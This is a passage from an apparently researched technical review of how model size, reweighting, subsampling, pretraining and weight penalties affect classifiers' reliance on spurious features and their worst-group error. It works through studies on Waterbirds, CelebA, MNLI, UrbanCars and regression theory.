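In the first experiment, they varied agreement. The higher the agreement, the more a large model size increased worst-group error. At 50% agreement, large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Counting the examples left to memorise leads to the same conclusion at both high and low agreement, since the spurious rule would leave 1,500 of them at 50% agreement.

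In the second, they changed the noise in the spurious numbers to vary what they call the spurious-core information ratio, which is the variance of the core noise divided by the variance of the spurious noise. The ratio is 100 in the main simulation. Small models did better than large ones only at ratios of 1 or more. By the count, the change comes at a ratio of about 2. At a ratio of 1, the spurious feature is as noisy as the core feature, and a model that followed it would have about 681 examples left to memorise.

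The count therefore predicts roughly when a larger model does worse, but it overestimates how much worse. A model that always followed the spurious feature would mislabel nearly every conflicting test example, but the large models mislabel only 55% of them. They must be combining the two features, and we need to know what memorising requires to work out the proportion.

### What does the theorem prove?

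Sagawa and colleagues mathematically analysed a linear classifier whose input is one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. When N is very large, any two examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, much as it can with Puli and colleagues' data.

With that many noise inputs, the classifier can fit every training example, and training leads to the max-margin solution, the weights with the smallest norm that give every example a margin of at least 1. Let c and s be the weights on the core and spurious features, and let σ² be the squared length of a noise pattern. If the two features alone give an example a margin m below 1, the noise weights have to supply the missing 1 − m. When the patterns are exactly at right angles, this adds (1 − m)²/σ² to the squared norm, so

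squared norm = c² + s² + (1/σ²) × sum of (1 − m)² over all examples with m below 1

A classifier that uses only a spurious feature with little noise has to memorise only the conflicting examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. A classifier that uses only a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, so its squared norm grows with the size of the training set. When conflicting examples are rare enough, the spurious-feature classifier has the smaller norm.

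The theorem covers all classifiers that fit the training data, including those that mix the features. It requires at least 2,000 agreeing examples for every conflicting one, at least 100 conflicting examples, a core noise variance of at least 1, very little noise in the spurious feature, and a limit on σ². Under these conditions, if N is large enough, the max-margin solution has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. By comparison, a reweighted classifier with no noise inputs has a worst-group error below 1/4 when the training set is very large, the ratio is the same 2,000 to one, the core noise variance is 1, and the spurious feature has no noise.

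The proof for the large model has three steps:

1. Give the spurious feature a weight of about 1.31 and the core feature none. The spurious value is always within 0.2 of +1 or −1, so every agreeing example has a margin of at least 1.05. A conflicting example may have a margin as low as −1.58, and the noise weights add 2.61 to bring it above 1. The squared norm is then about 1.7 + 6.8/σ² for each conflicting example.
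2. The max-margin solution has the smallest norm, so its norm cannot be larger than this. Each agreeing example that it memorises adds at least 0.81/σ². It can therefore memorise only about eight agreeing examples for each conflicting one, which is fewer than 1 in 200 when the ratio is 2,000 to one.
3. A classifier that relied mainly on the noisy core feature would have to memorise many more agreeing examples than that. The max-margin solution must therefore give the spurious feature a large weight, and this weight causes the errors on conflicting test examples.

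In step 1, the 1.7 is paid once and only the second term is multiplied by the number of conflicting examples.

The theorem requires at least 2,000 agreeing examples for each conflicting one, while Waterbirds has 19 and the simulation has nine. It also requires at least 100 conflicting examples, and therefore at least 200,000 agreeing ones, more than all the training portraits in CelebA. The simulation shows that the harm begins at far lower ratios, so the 2,000-to-1 ratio is needed only for the proof.

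The formula for the squared norm gives a better estimate of where the harm begins. Sagawa and colleagues found that the linear classifier and the random-feature simulation behaved alike once both were overparameterised, so the same formula should apply roughly to both. Choosing c and s to minimise it for the simulated data gives the following predictions, which are not results from the paper:

| Agreement | Weight on spurious feature ÷ weight on core feature | Predicted error on conflicting test examples |
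|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% |
| 70% | 0.43 | 28% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.21 | 58% |
| 95% | 1.80 | 79% |

The formula predicts an error of 58% at 90% agreement, close to the 55% in the simulation. The predicted error passes 50% at about 87% agreement, near the 84% from the simple count, but reliance rises gradually instead of switching abruptly. The formula also fits the second experiment better. At an information ratio of 1, it predicts an error of about 35%, already higher than the 28.5% of the best small model, whose error depends little on this ratio.

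This explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. In Waterbirds the bird always determines the label, so the noise would have to come from birds the model has trouble recognising. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold, and suggest that an accurate rule based on the core feature might instead be more complex, with a larger norm, which could also lead large models to rely on the shortcut. The linear model of Puli and colleagues is an example, since its core feature predicted the label perfectly but needed a weight ten times as large as the shortcut's.

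### Why does reweighting stop working?

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a positive constant. The max-margin solution depends only on which examples need a margin of at least 1, and reweighting doesn't change that. A linear classifier that can fit all its training data therefore reaches the same max-margin solution with or without reweighting.

The weights do matter earlier in training. When margins are large, the log loss is close to e^(−margin), and

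60 × e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − 4.1))

For a waterbird on land, the extra weight of about 60 therefore has the same effect on the loss as subtracting 4.1 from its margin. That is a large change when typical margins are around 5 but a small one when they are around 50. Gradient descent keeps increasing the margins after a model fits all its training data, so the extra weight matters less as training continues.

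The effect of importance weights also fades as networks train. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that the weights changed a network's decision boundary early in training, but that networks trained with very different importance weights later approached similar solutions. Some networks needed up to 200 passes through the data before their test accuracy settled, and more extreme weights slowed convergence. An experiment that stops after ten passes could therefore show a benefit from reweighting that longer training would remove. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also finds that the weights affect the speed of convergence, in an analysis of linear models on separable data.

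Whether the effect of the weights fades depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss falls as 1/margin² instead of exponentially, a weight of 60 has the same effect as dividing the margin by √60, or about 7.7, whether the margin is large or small. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that polynomial losses like this one restore the effect of weights in models that fit all their training data. Its theoretical analysis of how well such models generalise covers test sets whose class proportions differ from those in the training data.

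A different loss may not be enough to prevent shortcuts. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) analysed invariance conditions, which are meant to keep a classifier robust when circumstances change. They proved that in one simple setting, no learning method that fits every training example, even by a tiny margin, can satisfy these conditions. A method that leaves some training errors can satisfy them in the same setting. If this holds more widely, fitting all the exceptions to the shortcut causes the problem, whatever the loss.

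### Why does discarding data help?

Subsampling also balances the groups, by randomly removing examples from the larger ones until they are the same size as the smallest. Unlike reweighting, this changes the max-margin solution, because the discarded examples no longer constrain the margin.

In the simulation, balancing would leave 150 examples in each of the four groups. A model that follows the spurious feature would still have to memorise 300 conflicting examples, but a model that follows the core feature would have to memorise only about 95, down from 476.

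Sagawa and colleagues tried subsampling on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. In all three cases, larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training portraits, which is 1,387 from each group:

| Model for CelebA | Training data used | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reweighted | all | 11.3% | 25.6% |
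| Large, subsampled | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Trained on about 5,500 portraits, the large model did better on the worst group than the small one did when trained on more than 160,000. The discarded portraits were still useful for lowering average error, which was 4.6% for a large network trained on the full set in the ordinary way. Sagawa and colleagues therefore see a tension between using a large model and using all the data when the goal is a low worst-group error.

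Standard theory does not explain why discarding data should help. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that with fewer training examples, more classifiers fit the data, so a bound on the worst of them can only weaken. Their explanation is based on the extreme examples in each group, which determine the max-margin boundary.

Suppose two groups lie on a line and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 3,500 examples is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from its group's centre, while the most extreme of 56 is only about 2.3 away. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the two extremes that face each other, so it is about 0.65 standard deviations too close to the small group's centre. New examples from that group will fall on the wrong side more often. If the groups are made equal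 in size, the boundary returns to the middle. If the examples were instead spread evenly between fixed limits, the extremes of both groups would be close to those limits. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that discarding data makes no difference in that case.

This is related to the geometric skew described by Nagarajan and colleagues, in which a small sample of conflicting examples contains too few hard cases. Subsampling removes hard cases from the large groups rather than adding them to the small one.

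### When is reweighting better than discarding data?

Both arguments for subsampling concern models that can fit every training example. When a model can't fit them all, the example weights still affect the final solution, and discarding data wastes information.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied an intermediate case, last-layer retraining, in which only a network's final linear layer is trained again, often on a few thousand examples. Let δ be the number of inputs to that layer divided by the number of retraining examples, and let π be the share of the rarer class. Their theory assumes two bell-shaped classes, squared error and δ below 1. The weight on each example of the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

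weight = R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

where R = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. With a rare class of 20%, R is 4, and the formula gives:

| Inputs per retraining example (δ) | Weight needed on the rare class |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | no weight is large enough |

The usual weight is right only for a layer that is very small compared with the data. As the layer grows, the required weight rises without limit, and beyond δ = 2π no weight can equalise the errors. Reweighting can therefore stop working before the model can fit every example.

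Within the range where it works, the corrected weight gives a lower error than subsampling, because discarding data makes the layer larger relative to the remaining data. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart and δ is 0.2, the formulas give an error of about 5.5% with the corrected weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Stromberg and colleagues also found that larger weights were needed when they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-34 on CelebA, with straight hair as the label. They balanced classes, not groups defined by a spurious feature, although their framework also allows weights for groups.

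### Do the results hold in larger networks?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the two methods in pretrained networks. They used a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for two text datasets, MNLI and CivilComments. In MNLI, the spurious feature is negation words. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and its spurious feature is any mention of a demographic group.

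They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. They applied reweighting by drawing examples from rare groups more often, which has the same effect on average as giving them larger weights. They then repeated the choice using only models trained with weak regularisation and without early stopping:

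| Method | Worst-group accuracy, best settings (average of four datasets) | Change with weak regularisation and no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | −12 points |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | −1.5 points |

With good settings, reweighting and subsampling were about equally accurate. Without them, the advantage of reweighting over ordinary training shrank from about 5 points to about 2, while subsampling kept nearly all of its accuracy. The theory predicts this for models that fit their training data.

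Early stopping may help partly because it turns reweighting into a kind of subsampling. When training draws rare examples very often, it can use all of them within a few passes, before it has used much of the majority. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that training for their best reweighted CelebA model had used only 44% of the majority examples when it stopped.

Balancing worked less well on MNLI, where negation words appear in only a small part of the data. Reweighting reached 69.6% and subsampling 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for a method that focuses on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding so much data hurt performance more than removing a mild spurious correlation helped.

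Group labels are often missing, so many methods first try to find the conflicting examples, then give them more weight in a second round of training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes this as a substantial line of work and identifies finding the examples as the main difficulty. Even a perfect list of them would not guarantee an improvement, because the extra weight can lose its effect if the second round continues until the model fits all the training data.

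A simpler option that needs no group labels is to balance the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) did this with newer pretrained networks, trained until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the smaller class more weight helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed, and the final models were no better than those trained without balancing. The researchers think the networks overfitted the smallest group, whose examples had very large weights.

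Balancing the classes by discarding examples from the larger one worked well on CelebA but badly on Waterbirds, because the benefit depends on which examples are removed. In CelebA, the rarest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so balancing keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class, so balancing would cut them from 184 to about 56.

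LaBonte and colleagues also varied model size, from 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well beyond the size at which the models fitted all their training data, while on CivilComments it declined slightly beyond that size. With unsuitable balancing or none, larger models did about as well as small ones on some datasets and clearly worse on others.

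These results narrow the 2020 conclusion without contradicting it. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that size helps once the data are balanced by subsampling. But LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes, which leaves a spurious correlation in the data, and size still helped. One likely reason is that they fine-tuned whole pretrained networks, which already had useful features for recognising objects. A model that can recognise the core feature well has fewer examples left to memorise.

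## Does size raise reliance under ordinary training?

Under ordinary training, which gives rare groups no extra weight, a larger model's worst-group error is usually about the same as a small model's, and sometimes lower. This is partly because small models already do badly on the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues repeated their 2020 experiments without reweighting. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width, about 44% on Waterbirds, and never below 48% on the simulated data. Average error still improved with size and was lowest in very large models, at 4.6% on CelebA, 4.2% on Waterbirds and 9.0% on the simulated data. Since the worst group hardly improved, the gains must have come from the other groups.

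### A test across architectures

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) ran a much broader set of experiments with ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used four tasks:

| Task | Spurious feature | Training examples | Examples in the rare group they tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 4,795 | 56 |
| CelebA, blond hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
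| CelebA, lipstick | earrings | 162,770 | 4,516 |
| MNLI (about half of it) | negation words | 205,357 | 1,483 |

For the three image tasks, the researchers varied depth in ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and in VGG, an older family of image networks. They varied width in ResNet-18 and in MobileNet, a network small enough for phones. For MNLI, they varied the depth and width of BERT. These models were all pretrained, but the researchers also trained other ResNet and BERT models from random starting weights.

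They trained each model until it fit all or nearly all of its training data, using the same settings for every size in a series. To reduce noise, they averaged the error over the last ten passes through the data. They also repeated the experiments after reshuffling the examples between the training and test sets, keeping the group proportions fixed.

| Effect of a larger model on worst-group error | Waterbirds | Both CelebA tasks | MNLI |
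|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | falls | little change | falls |
| Random starting weights | little change | little change | little change |

Increasing model size did not significantly raise worst-group error in any of these series. The researchers also tried the random-feature method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, and worst-group error again settled around 50% for large models.

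The largest improvement they describe is on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet-152's worst-group error was "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18's. They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the smaller network's error. If the smaller network's error was 60%, close to the figure they give elsewhere for ordinary training on Waterbirds, a fall of 18.39 points would bring it to about 42%, and a relative fall of 18.39% to about 49%. In either case, the larger network would still get more than two in five pictures from the worst group wrong.

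Changing the training objective helped more than changing the model's size. Pham and colleagues compare their ordinary networks with the 2019 networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 39.5% for the ordinary network and 84.6% for Sagawa and colleagues' network. The comparison is loose because the 2019 networks were also strongly regularised. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models only when group labels are unavailable.

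### Why doesn't this contradict the harm found with reweighting?

The two findings agree about large models and differ about small ones:

| Worst-group error | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | about 44% | about 44% |
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6% | rises above 60% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | above 50% | above 50% |

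Reweighting helps small models a great deal, but most of that benefit disappears once a model can fit every training example. Ordinary training never provides this benefit, so increasing model size cannot remove it.

In the simulated data, small models do badly without reweighting because the spurious rule is wrong on only 10% of the training examples, while the core rule is wrong on about 16%. A model that minimises average error and cannot memorise examples should therefore rely on the spurious feature. Reweighting changes the training objective so that it favours the core feature instead.

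Combining the two features with the odds rule lowers the average error further, to about 7%, the lowest any classifier can reach on these data. The resulting classifier is wrong on about 2% of agreeing examples and 54% of conflicting ones. Heavy reliance on the spurious feature is therefore correct when the goal is to minimize average error, as it is in ordinary training, and a larger model that came closer to this minimum would not have a low worst-group error.

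The same reasoning applies to Waterbirds, where the bird predicts the label better than the background does only once the network recognises the bird more than 95% of the time. Making a model larger should then reduce reliance on the background if it raises recognition above that level, and have much less effect if it doesn't.

Later papers don't always distinguish between the two objectives. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, say that ordinary training caused the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found, but that harm came from the reweighted models.

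The absence of harm in these experiments also does not hold in every setting. Deeper networks relied more on the available feature under ordinary training in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data. Their test grid can also reveal changes in reliance that worst-group error on photographs would miss.

### Is the benefit due to size or pretraining?

Pham and colleagues compared pretrained networks. A larger pretrained network has more capacity, but it has usually also learned better features from ImageNet. Either difference could explain the improvement on Waterbirds.

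One way to separate them is to remove pretraining and vary only the size. Pham and colleagues found no benefit from size in that case, and Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) also found none in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers on Waterbirds from random weights, trying different learning rates and regularisation strengths at each size, and the larger networks were no more accurate. The ordinary classifier in their main comparison was right on 88.8% of pictures overall and 32.2% in the worst group. The pretrained ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 reached 60.0% in its worst group.

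The opposite test keeps the size fixed and varies the pretraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares ResNet-50 networks that started either from random weights or from one of four kinds of ImageNet pretraining, only one of which used the ImageNet labels. On Waterbirds, the network trained from random weights was not competitive with any of the pretrained ones. It was also worse on CelebA, but by much less. Pretraining was also crucial for BERT on MNLI, though the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

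ImageNet features can even be enough without further training of the network's main layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) took a network trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new final layer to group-balanced data, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds. The network already contained features that distinguish the birds, but balanced data was needed to train a final layer that used them. On CelebA, a network without pretraining reached 85% with the same method.

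Pham and colleagues found that size helps on the same datasets where pretraining matters most. A likely reason is the amount of training data. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, so a network depends on what it learned in pretraining. CelebA has more than 160,000 training portraits, and hair colour is a simple feature, so a network can learn it without pretraining.

Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the small and large ResNets had both learned from ImageNet and the large ones still did better on Waterbirds. Size seems to help mainly by letting a network learn more from its pretraining data. Showing that it helps in any other way would require comparing small and large networks that recognise birds equally well at the start, which none of these experiments did.

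Pretraining can also introduce new shortcuts. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares Waterbirds networks with and without ImageNet pretraining by tracing which training pictures influence each prediction. The networks without pretraining used yellow objects in the background as a cue. The pretrained networks relied less on yellow, but they used a new cue, the human faces in the background of some pictures.

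Size can also confound comparisons between different kinds of classifier. Li and colleagues studied generative classifiers, which learn what inputs with each label look like, then choose the label that makes a new input most probable. Their generative classifier for Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, but it had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. They therefore compared two text models of the same size and design on CivilComments. The generative one had a worst-group accuracy of 61.4% and the ordinary one 35.7%, so size cannot explain the difference. The generative model's average accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

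### Do newer pretrained networks give the same result?

The 2020 and 2021 experiments used networks that are now old and mostly small. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues updated them with newer image networks (ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin) and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 109 million weights. They also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments.

LaBonte and colleagues mainly added class balancing. In the repeated ResNet experiments on Waterbirds, increasing network size helped much more with balancing than without it. This held whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised the accuracy of ResNets of every size but didn't change the trend. They therefore think Pham and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about the benefits of size.

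But Pham and colleagues also underestimated the risks, since larger models can do worse without suitable balancing. The largest declines were on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the declines.

The benefit of size under ordinary training is clearest on MNLI, because its three labels are already equally common and balancing them changes nothing. Larger BERT models had much better worst-group accuracy on this dataset. None of them fitted all the training data, and LaBonte and colleagues suggest that this is why size helped so much. A model that can't memorise the exceptions has to reduce its loss on them in some other way. Across all their datasets, increasing the size of suitably balanced models raised worst-group accuracy by up to 40 percentage points before they could fit all the training data, and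 by up to 12 points after that.

But an inability to memorise is probably not the only reason. Pham and colleagues trained their BERT models on MNLI until the models fitted nearly all the data, and the larger pretrained ones still did better.

### Can a larger network swap one shortcut for another?

Worst-group error measures reliance on one spurious feature that researchers know about. A larger network could rely less on that feature and more on another that nobody has labelled.

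In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts of this kind. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and areas of colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as stripes. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough to make a network choose a particular class.

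To find shortcuts, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class, deleted the rest from every test picture, and ran the network again. If the network still recognised the class, but also mistook many other pictures for it, they counted those frequencies as a shortcut.

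They compared a ResNet-18 and a larger ResNet-50, both trained on ten classes from ImageNet:

| Class whose frequencies remain | ResNet-18: own pictures recognised | ResNet-18: other pictures assigned to the class | ResNet-50: own pictures recognised | ResNet-50: other pictures assigned to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80% | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| Container ship | 54% | 19% | 70% | 23% |
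| Airliner | 8% | 0.4% | 54% | 22% |

The larger network had a much weaker shortcut for zebras, a slightly stronger one for container ships, and a new one for airliners. ViT-B, a large transformer, also showed signs of shortcuts for container ships and Siamese cats. The researchers selected the frequencies for that test using a version of ResNet-18, so networks with different designs seem to find some of the same shortcuts in the same data.

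They also tested the networks on paintings, toys, sketches and other renderings of related objects. ResNet-18 recognised 36.7% on average and ResNet-50 recognised 37.4%, so the larger network was hardly better when the style changed.

These results are weaker evidence about reliance than an experiment with conflicting examples would be. Stripes are part of what a zebra looks like, so a network that recognises zebras by their stripes is using a genuine feature too narrowly. A picture with 95% of its frequencies removed is also unlike anything in the training data. The percentages suggest that there were only 50 test pictures per class, and each row compares only two networks. The results show that a larger network can have shortcuts that a smaller one lacks, but not whether shortcuts become more or less common with size.

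### What happens in vision-language models?

Many current image classifiers work without training on a labelled dataset for their task. A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. It classifies a picture by choosing the class whose short description matches it most closely. Its training gives rare groups no extra weight, so any spurious correlations in the web data can affect its answers.

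*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models of this kind, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. It measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains city cars and country cars, and its two spurious features are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A country car, such as a pickup truck, conflicts with both features when it appears on a city street next to a traffic light.

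Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 for the worst group in CelebA and 0.05 for the worst group in UrbanCars. (A value of 1 means that larger models always rank higher, and 0 means no relation.) Larger models also tend to have more and better training data, so the researchers then looked at 11 sets of models that differed only in size:

| Measure | Average change with a larger model | Comparisons where the larger model was better |
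|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 of 26 |

The average for UrbanCars hides large swings in both directions. The 26 comparisons also overlap, because a set with three sizes contributes three pairs. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives a clearer picture:

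| Models | Change in UrbanCars worst-group accuracy, smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, all trained on WebLI-10B | −32.0, −25.6, −24.8, −10.4, −4.8 |
| Six sets of CLIP and CLIPA models, trained on other data | −45.6, 0, +5.6, +5.6, +5.9, +7.6 |

Every set of SigLIP models got worse with size, but only one of the other six sets did. The harm therefore seems to depend on the training method or the training data, and the average of −4.22 points is a poor guide to any one family's result.

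Larger models seem to make more use of context, since size correlated less with accuracy when the context conflicted with the car. The correlation was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the second object did, and 0.16 when both did. Larger models are better at recognising cars, but they are probably also better at recognising city streets and cows, which helps only when these match the car.

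The wording of the class descriptions also affects the result. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of 80 description templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is no longer close to zero but still far below the figure for ImageNet.

The amount of training data was a more consistent predictor than size, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. How the data is selected also seems to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% in the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the models in the two averages also differ in design. In their comparisons of models with the same design, larger and more carefully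 filtered collections still tended to give better results.

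## Does regularisation reduce reliance?

Regularisation restricts what a model can fit without making the model smaller. The most common form is a weight penalty, also called L2 or ridge regularisation, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. A strong penalty lowers the worst-group error of large reweighted models. But in regression with ordinary training, a penalty can make a model rely on a spurious feature it would not otherwise use.

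### What does a strong penalty do to large classifiers?

The large reweighted models that did badly on rare groups had little or no penalty. For the CelebA networks, λ was 0.0001, and the classifiers for Waterbirds and the simulated data had no penalty. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with λ at 0.1, which stopped even the largest models from fitting all their training examples.

| Training method | Worst-group error of large models with the strong penalty |
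|---|---|
| Reweighting | much lower than before |
| Ordinary training | still poor, and similar to before or worse |
| Subsampling | still low |

The penalty made little difference to small models. Among the reweighted models, a small one still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the simulated data, but larger models did better on Waterbirds.

The researchers also fixed the model size at 10,000 random features and varied the penalty strength λ from one billionth to 100 on Waterbirds and the simulated data. With reweighting, worst-group error was lowest when the penalty was strong enough to leave some training errors. Average error was lowest with almost no penalty, so again no single model minimised both. With ordinary training, worst-group error was poor at every penalty strength. A penalty therefore doesn't replace reweighting, but large models need one for reweighting to work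 well.

### How can regression reveal reliance?

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed ordinary training mathematically. In their main setting, each input has d core numbers and d spurious numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus random noise. The spurious numbers correlate with the core ones but add no information about the label once the core numbers are known. The model is also a weighted sum, trained to minimise squared error plus the penalty.

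They measure reliance by replacing the core feature. Take a picture of a boat on blue water, keep the water, and put in the foreground of another picture chosen at random. If the model's output still tends to match the original label, only the background can be responsible. Their measure is

C = covariance between the original label and the output after the core feature is replaced

A model that ignores the spurious feature has a C of zero. A positive C limits how accurate the model can be when core and spurious features vary independently. If outputs and noise-free labels both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). With a C of 0.6, the error is at least 0.4, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts the mean.

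Without a penalty, and with at least as many training examples as inputs, C is zero on average. The fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error caused entirely by label noise. The true weights on the spurious numbers are zero, and the noise is as likely to push the fitted weights up as down. In any one training set C may differ slightly from zero, but the difference shrinks with more data.

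This result depends on the model fully observing the core feature. In the coloured digits of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, colour contained information about the label that shape did not, so unpenalised regression would use colour.

### How does a penalty create reliance?

Bombari and Mondelli's first theorem gives the value of C when there is a penalty. For normally distributed inputs, with the numbers of examples and inputs both large and in proportion to each other, C is close to

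C ≈ θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

Here θ is the list of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the spurious entries of a list and sets the core ones to zero. The number τ is the effective penalty, which solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) × trace[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ]

where n is the number of training examples and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The effective penalty is larger than λ because a finite training set leaves some uncertainty about the weights. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, τ is at most λ/0.6, and with far more examples it is close to λ. If there are more inputs than examples, the equation gives a positive τ even as λ approaches zero. The absence of reliance without a penalty therefore requires enough data.

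How much reliance a given τ produces depends on how much the spurious feature still varies once the core feature is known. Split Σ into blocks, with x for the core numbers and y for the spurious ones. The remaining variation is the Schur complement,

S = Σ_yy − Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy

If S is small, the spurious feature is almost a copy of the core feature, so moving weight from one to the other has little effect on a model's predictions.

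The simplest case has one core number and one spurious number, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of α between them. The true weights are 1 and 0, S is 1 − α², and the formula becomes

C = τα² / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

If both features take only the values +1 and −1, a correlation of 0.9 means they match in 95% of examples, and a correlation of 0.5 means 75%. With τ at 0.1, C is about 0.20 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.03 when it is 0.5. These values and the table below illustrate the formula and are not experimental results.

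| Effective penalty τ (α = 0.9) | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The penalty has this effect because it applies to squared weights. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two features reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. When the features match in 95% of examples, the split changes few predictions, so it lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error.

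C peaks at about 0.28, where τ equals √S, or 0.44. It then falls because a strong penalty shrinks all the weights, which makes the output small and lowers its covariance with anything. This fall is misleading, because the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.9. C measures only how much the spurious feature moves the output, without comparing it with the core feature.

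This kind of reliance also doesn't have to cause classification errors. In the two-variable case, the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight, so the output keeps the correct sign when the two features conflict and are equal in size. To reverse the sign, a conflicting spurious feature would have to be more than three times as large as the core feature at τ = 0.1, but only about a third larger at τ = 1.

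### Why does a good penalty for average error leave some reliance?

A small penalty usually lowers the error on new examples from the same source, because it reduces the influence of noise in the training labels. Bombari and Mondelli proved that this creates a trade-off between test error and C. When there are more examples than inputs, test error falls as λ increases from zero, then eventually rises. If the core numbers are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, C starts at zero and keeps rising at least until τ reaches the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of S. With enough examples per input, the λ that minimises test error is in the range where C is still rising.

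A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the training source will therefore choose a model with some reliance. In the paper's experiments with normally distributed data and coloured digits, test error fell while C rose over a range of λ around 0.1.

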